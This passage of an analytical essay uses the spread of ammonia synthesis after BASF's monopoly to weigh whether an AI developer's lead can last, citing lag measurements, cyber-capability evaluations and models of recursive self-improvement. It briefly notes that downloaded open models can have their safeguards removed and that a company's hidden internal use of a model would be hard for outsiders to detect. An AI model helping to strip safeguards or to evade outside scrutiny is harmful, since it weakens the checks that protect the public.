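ASML is a single example chosen for its long lead, so it cannot show how common such leads are, but it suggests why BASF's was shorter. Casale and Fauser could each start with an old gun barrel, and they could use higher pressure or purer hydrogen in place of BASF's active catalyst or its gas purification. A rival to ASML would need mirrors and light sources that very few companies can make, and nobody has yet found an easier way to build such a machine. ASML also sells its machines to competing chipmakers, so most of its customers have little reason to pay to develop a second supplier. BASF sold fertilizer and kept the process to itself, so foreign firms that wanted to make their own ammonia had good reason to back a competitor.

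Chinese chipmakers are in a similar position today, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them its extreme ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

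## What the case implies for claims of a durable AI lead

The history of ammonia synthesis suggests an argument about AI, which has five steps:

1. BASF had patents, secrets, know-how and very large plants.
2. Rivals still made synthetic ammonia within about a decade of Oppau's opening.
3. They could do so because Oppau had proved that the process worked, there were several technical routes, competing inventors sold theirs, and governments wanted their own supply.
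4. AI shares these four causes.
5. A durable AI lead, one that rivals do not close while it matters, is therefore unlikely.

The second premise is true of BASF's monopoly but not of its output, since German works still made about three-quarters of the world's synthetic ammonia in 1926–27. Germany's defeat probably shortened the monopoly, though by less than the war did. The third premise needs a small correction. Governments helped mainly through wartime spending and access to Oppau, and their own plants came late. Most of the doubt is about the fourth premise.

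Others have made parts of this argument using different examples. *Decisive Economic Advantage* says that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, but then asks whether AI could be an exception. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) ask which goods and technologies a government should treat as strategic, and use nitrates in 1914–18 as an example of an import that an enemy can cut off. They say in footnotes that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without synthetic nitrogen, and that early advantages generally fade as a technology matures and its designs become standard, with computer chips as an exception. They do not discuss how other countries learned to make ammonia, and neither work uses the spread of ammonia synthesis to argue that an AI lead would be short.

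### Whether AI shares the four causes

Competitors learn that something can be done faster in AI than they did in ammonia synthesis. Once a company releases a model, they can test it the same day. They can also train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, whereas BASF's rivals could not learn how its converter worked by studying the fertilizer it sold.

AI developers can also take more than one technical route. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a model that appeared to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Its methods used computing power more efficiently, but they only reduced the number of chips it needed, whereas Casale's high pressure made BASF's very active catalyst unnecessary. Developers of the strongest models still need a great many advanced chips, which only a few companies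 can make.

Competing suppliers of AI models are easy to find, and some charge nothing. Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developers cannot take these models back. But a download is worth less in one respect than Casale's licence, which came with equipment and visiting staff, because it provides a finished product without most of the knowledge needed to train a better one.

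That knowledge may be hard to get in other ways. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who argue that the know-how now belongs to whole organizations, so a rival could not get it from a licence, stolen blueprints or kidnapped engineers. Brunner Mond, however, got much of what it needed from two engineers with drawings of Leuna. AI companies probably fall between these cases, since a few researchers can take important ideas to a new employer but not their old employer's computers.

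Governments want AI too, and by 2019 so many were interested that the World Economic Forum published a guide to writing national strategies. But governments also try to slow its spread. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, whereas in the ammonia case Britain, France and the United States all helped their own firms get BASF's process. Ding and Dafoe point out that export controls can lose the leader sales. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment, and European and Japanese competitors could take the sales they gave up, much as Casale gained customers when BASF refused to license its process.

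### How far behind the followers are

If the fourth premise is right, followers should stay close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organization, measured the gap in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

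This measure is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled test results. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, and the leading score had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

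The average score gap was 8 points. Epoch compares this to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four to about eight months.

First place on Epoch's scores also changed hands four times within seven months of OpenAI taking it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI lost it to Google in November, regained it in December, lost it again on 19 February 2026 and regained it on 5 March. Some of these changes may not be real, since Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI model that overtook it in December differed by less than a point, and the margin of error on each was more than ten points wide. Still, no company was clearly ahead for long. Both companies are American, so these changes are not evidence about a country's lead. The lag of open models is a better guide to that, because the strongest ones in early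 2026 were Chinese.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

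Newer results do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber in October 2026 and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test in September.

| Measure | Models or period covered | Lag of open models, months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch, general index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
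| AISI, cyber | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, cyber | Open models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch, furniture assembly from photographs | Published September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch, cyber | Published October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend across organizations. Other evaluators describe the gap as large without giving it in months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2. It still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin in a joint test by CAISI and AISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One possible reason is that Kimi K3's developers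 relied on distillation, which may be better at teaching a model to imitate answers than to solve the hardest problems.

Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune their models to these tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give eight months, but every estimate is still well under BASF's eight-year lead.

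### Why eight years and eight months are hard to compare

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability if we know how fast the leaders are improving. One common measure is the length of task a system can complete, in the time a skilled person would need for it. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. A follower that is L months behind can then do tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

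2^(L/4)

If the leader can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, the followers compare as follows:

| Lag, months | Factor | Longest task the follower can do, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 |

A follower with a steady lag keeps pace with the leader but does not catch up. After two more years, or six doublings, the leader could do 1,024-hour tasks and the follower, four months behind, could do 512-hour tasks. The leader's tasks would still be twice as long, but the difference would have grown from 8 hours to 512.

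At the same rate, a lead of 95 months, as long as BASF's, would be a factor of 2^(95/4), or about 14 million, in task length. Ammonia capacity grew much more slowly. By Ernst's figures, world capacity for synthetic ammonia, counting works under construction, grew about 140-fold between the end of 1913 and 1927, doubling about every two years. BASF's monopoly lasted for roughly four of those doublings, whereas four doublings of task length would take 16 months.

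Judging by the 16-month figure, a lead of a year or two in AI could have effects as large as those of BASF's lead of nearly eight years. The figure is not a forecast, because tons of capacity and hours of work measure different things.

Catching up in AI also involves different work. Someone who wanted to make ammonia in 1921 had to order forgings, build gas generators and train operators, and even a buyer with a complete licence needed almost two years. An AI developer also needs buildings, chips and power, but once it has them it can use them to train one model after another. The time needed to build a first ammonia plant is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI developer needs to match a competitor's latest model.

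### When a lead grows by itself

The strongest objection to the argument from ammonia is that in AI, the leader's progress might depend on being ahead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. BASF's engineers learned from running their plants, but the ammonia they made did not help them design the next converter.

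Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI and that this speeds up the work. It also reports that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the effect would have to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. In simplified form, their model is

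rate of improvement in A = x × A^φ

Here x stands for outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. The exponent φ combines two effects. Past progress can make further progress harder or easier, and better AI can do more of the research. If φ is above 1, the percentage growth of A keeps rising even when x stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

The same exponent determines what happens to a lead, though they do not make this point. Suppose two companies have the same x and learn nothing from each other, and the leader's A is 4 while the follower's is 1. If φ is 0.5, the square root of A rises by the same amount for both. By the time it has risen by 10, the ratio between them is

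(2 + 10)² / (1 + 10)² ≈ 1.2

so most of the lead has gone. If φ is exactly 1, the ratio stays at 4. If φ is 2, it is 1/A that changes equally for both, by falling. Once it has fallen by 0.2, the ratio is

(1 − 0.2) / (0.25 − 0.2) = 16

and it is still growing. A durable lead between otherwise equal companies therefore requires φ to be at least 1. Any leak of ideas from the leader raises the bar further.

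In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that past progress alone gives an exponent well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. AI also has the second effect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold is reached if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports from AI companies' engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which write and run software on their own. By this estimate, the feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be.

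A loop of that strength still matters. If it stays constant, each improvement brings 0.6 of a further improvement, then 0.36 and so on, and the total is

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times what the outside inputs would achieve alone. But a follower using a model a few months older gets nearly the same help, so this kind of boost speeds up the whole field without doing much to separate the companies in it.

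The 9 percent figure is uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. In a 2026 note for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The figure is evidence that the compounding lead has probably not started, but it is much weaker evidence about whether it will.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In that simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This is consistent with the other paper Basil Halperin worked on, because that paper estimates the strength of the loop today, while the simulation assumes that machines have taken over all software research.

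The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth that becomes infinite is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time from each better model to the next must shrink rapidly towards zero. This is a good objection to infinite growth, but a weaker one to a durable lead. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would be enough for a leader to pull away.

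Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half. The ammonia industry had the same problem once hydrogen made up most of the cost, so better converters could save little more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come partly in spurts. A spurt would widen the leader's advantage for a while, but followers could catch up when it ended.

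The leader's advantage might also grow only in some kinds of work. AI may get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at the broader work that most customers pay for. A company's lead could then keep growing in AI research while remaining ordinary in its market.

### Computing power and hidden models

In the calculation above, both companies had the same outside inputs, but a leader may be able to buy more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a "hardware moat", in which income from AI pays for more computing power, which produces better models and more income. This could preserve the leader's advantage even if the followers learned every technical secret.

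The paper simulates competition between a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still growing. Self-improving AI played a part in 96 percent of these cases. In 82 of the 4,000 runs, the leader reached this point by accumulation alone, nearly always through the hardware moat. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

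The percentages are the share of combinations of assumptions that produce such an outcome, not the probability that it will happen. The model also has two blocs and no third parties, so it cannot represent a seller like Casale.

Computing power could nonetheless protect an AI leader better than money protected BASF. Nobody has yet found as cheap a way to the frontier of AI as Casale found into ammonia. How much the concentration of computing power matters depends partly on whether the leader can keep its research secret. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip many of them, as General Chemical could with BASF's catalyst. If the results stay secret, the follower has to run the failed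 experiments itself.

Unreleased models also make the lag hard to measure, because Epoch can rank only models with enough public test results. The leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lag may be longer than any in the table. Competitors can't use a hidden model to see what is possible or copy its answers. BASF never had to choose between selling its product and keeping competitors from learning from it, because it could sell ammonia without revealing how to make it.

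A company that keeps a model hidden also gives up the revenue from selling access to it, and a company that needs billions for chips may not be able to do that for long. But if it used the model to speed up its own research, outsiders would have trouble noticing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power AI companies spend on running models to do research, and ask the companies to publish it.

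### When a short lead is long enough

A temporary lead matters if it lasts long enough for its owner to use it. Germany's monopoly on ammonia synthesis ended in 1921, after Germany had relied on the process during the First World War. BASF's Oppau plant had opened less than eleven months before the war began. If BASF had been three years slower, Germany would have faced the blockade with cyanamide, coke ovens and its stocks of nitrate, but no working ammonia plant to enlarge.

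Germany, however, needed to have the process in time, and would have needed it just as much if Britain had also been able to make synthetic ammonia. A lead matters more directly when one side can do something to its opponent that the opponent cannot yet do or prevent. Cyberattacks are the clearest case in AI. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Its researchers warn that their figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag does not indicate how soon open models will match those jumps.

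AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. A software flaw fixed in the fourth month stays fixed after the open models catch up, though an attacker with early access could do equally lasting damage in the same four months.
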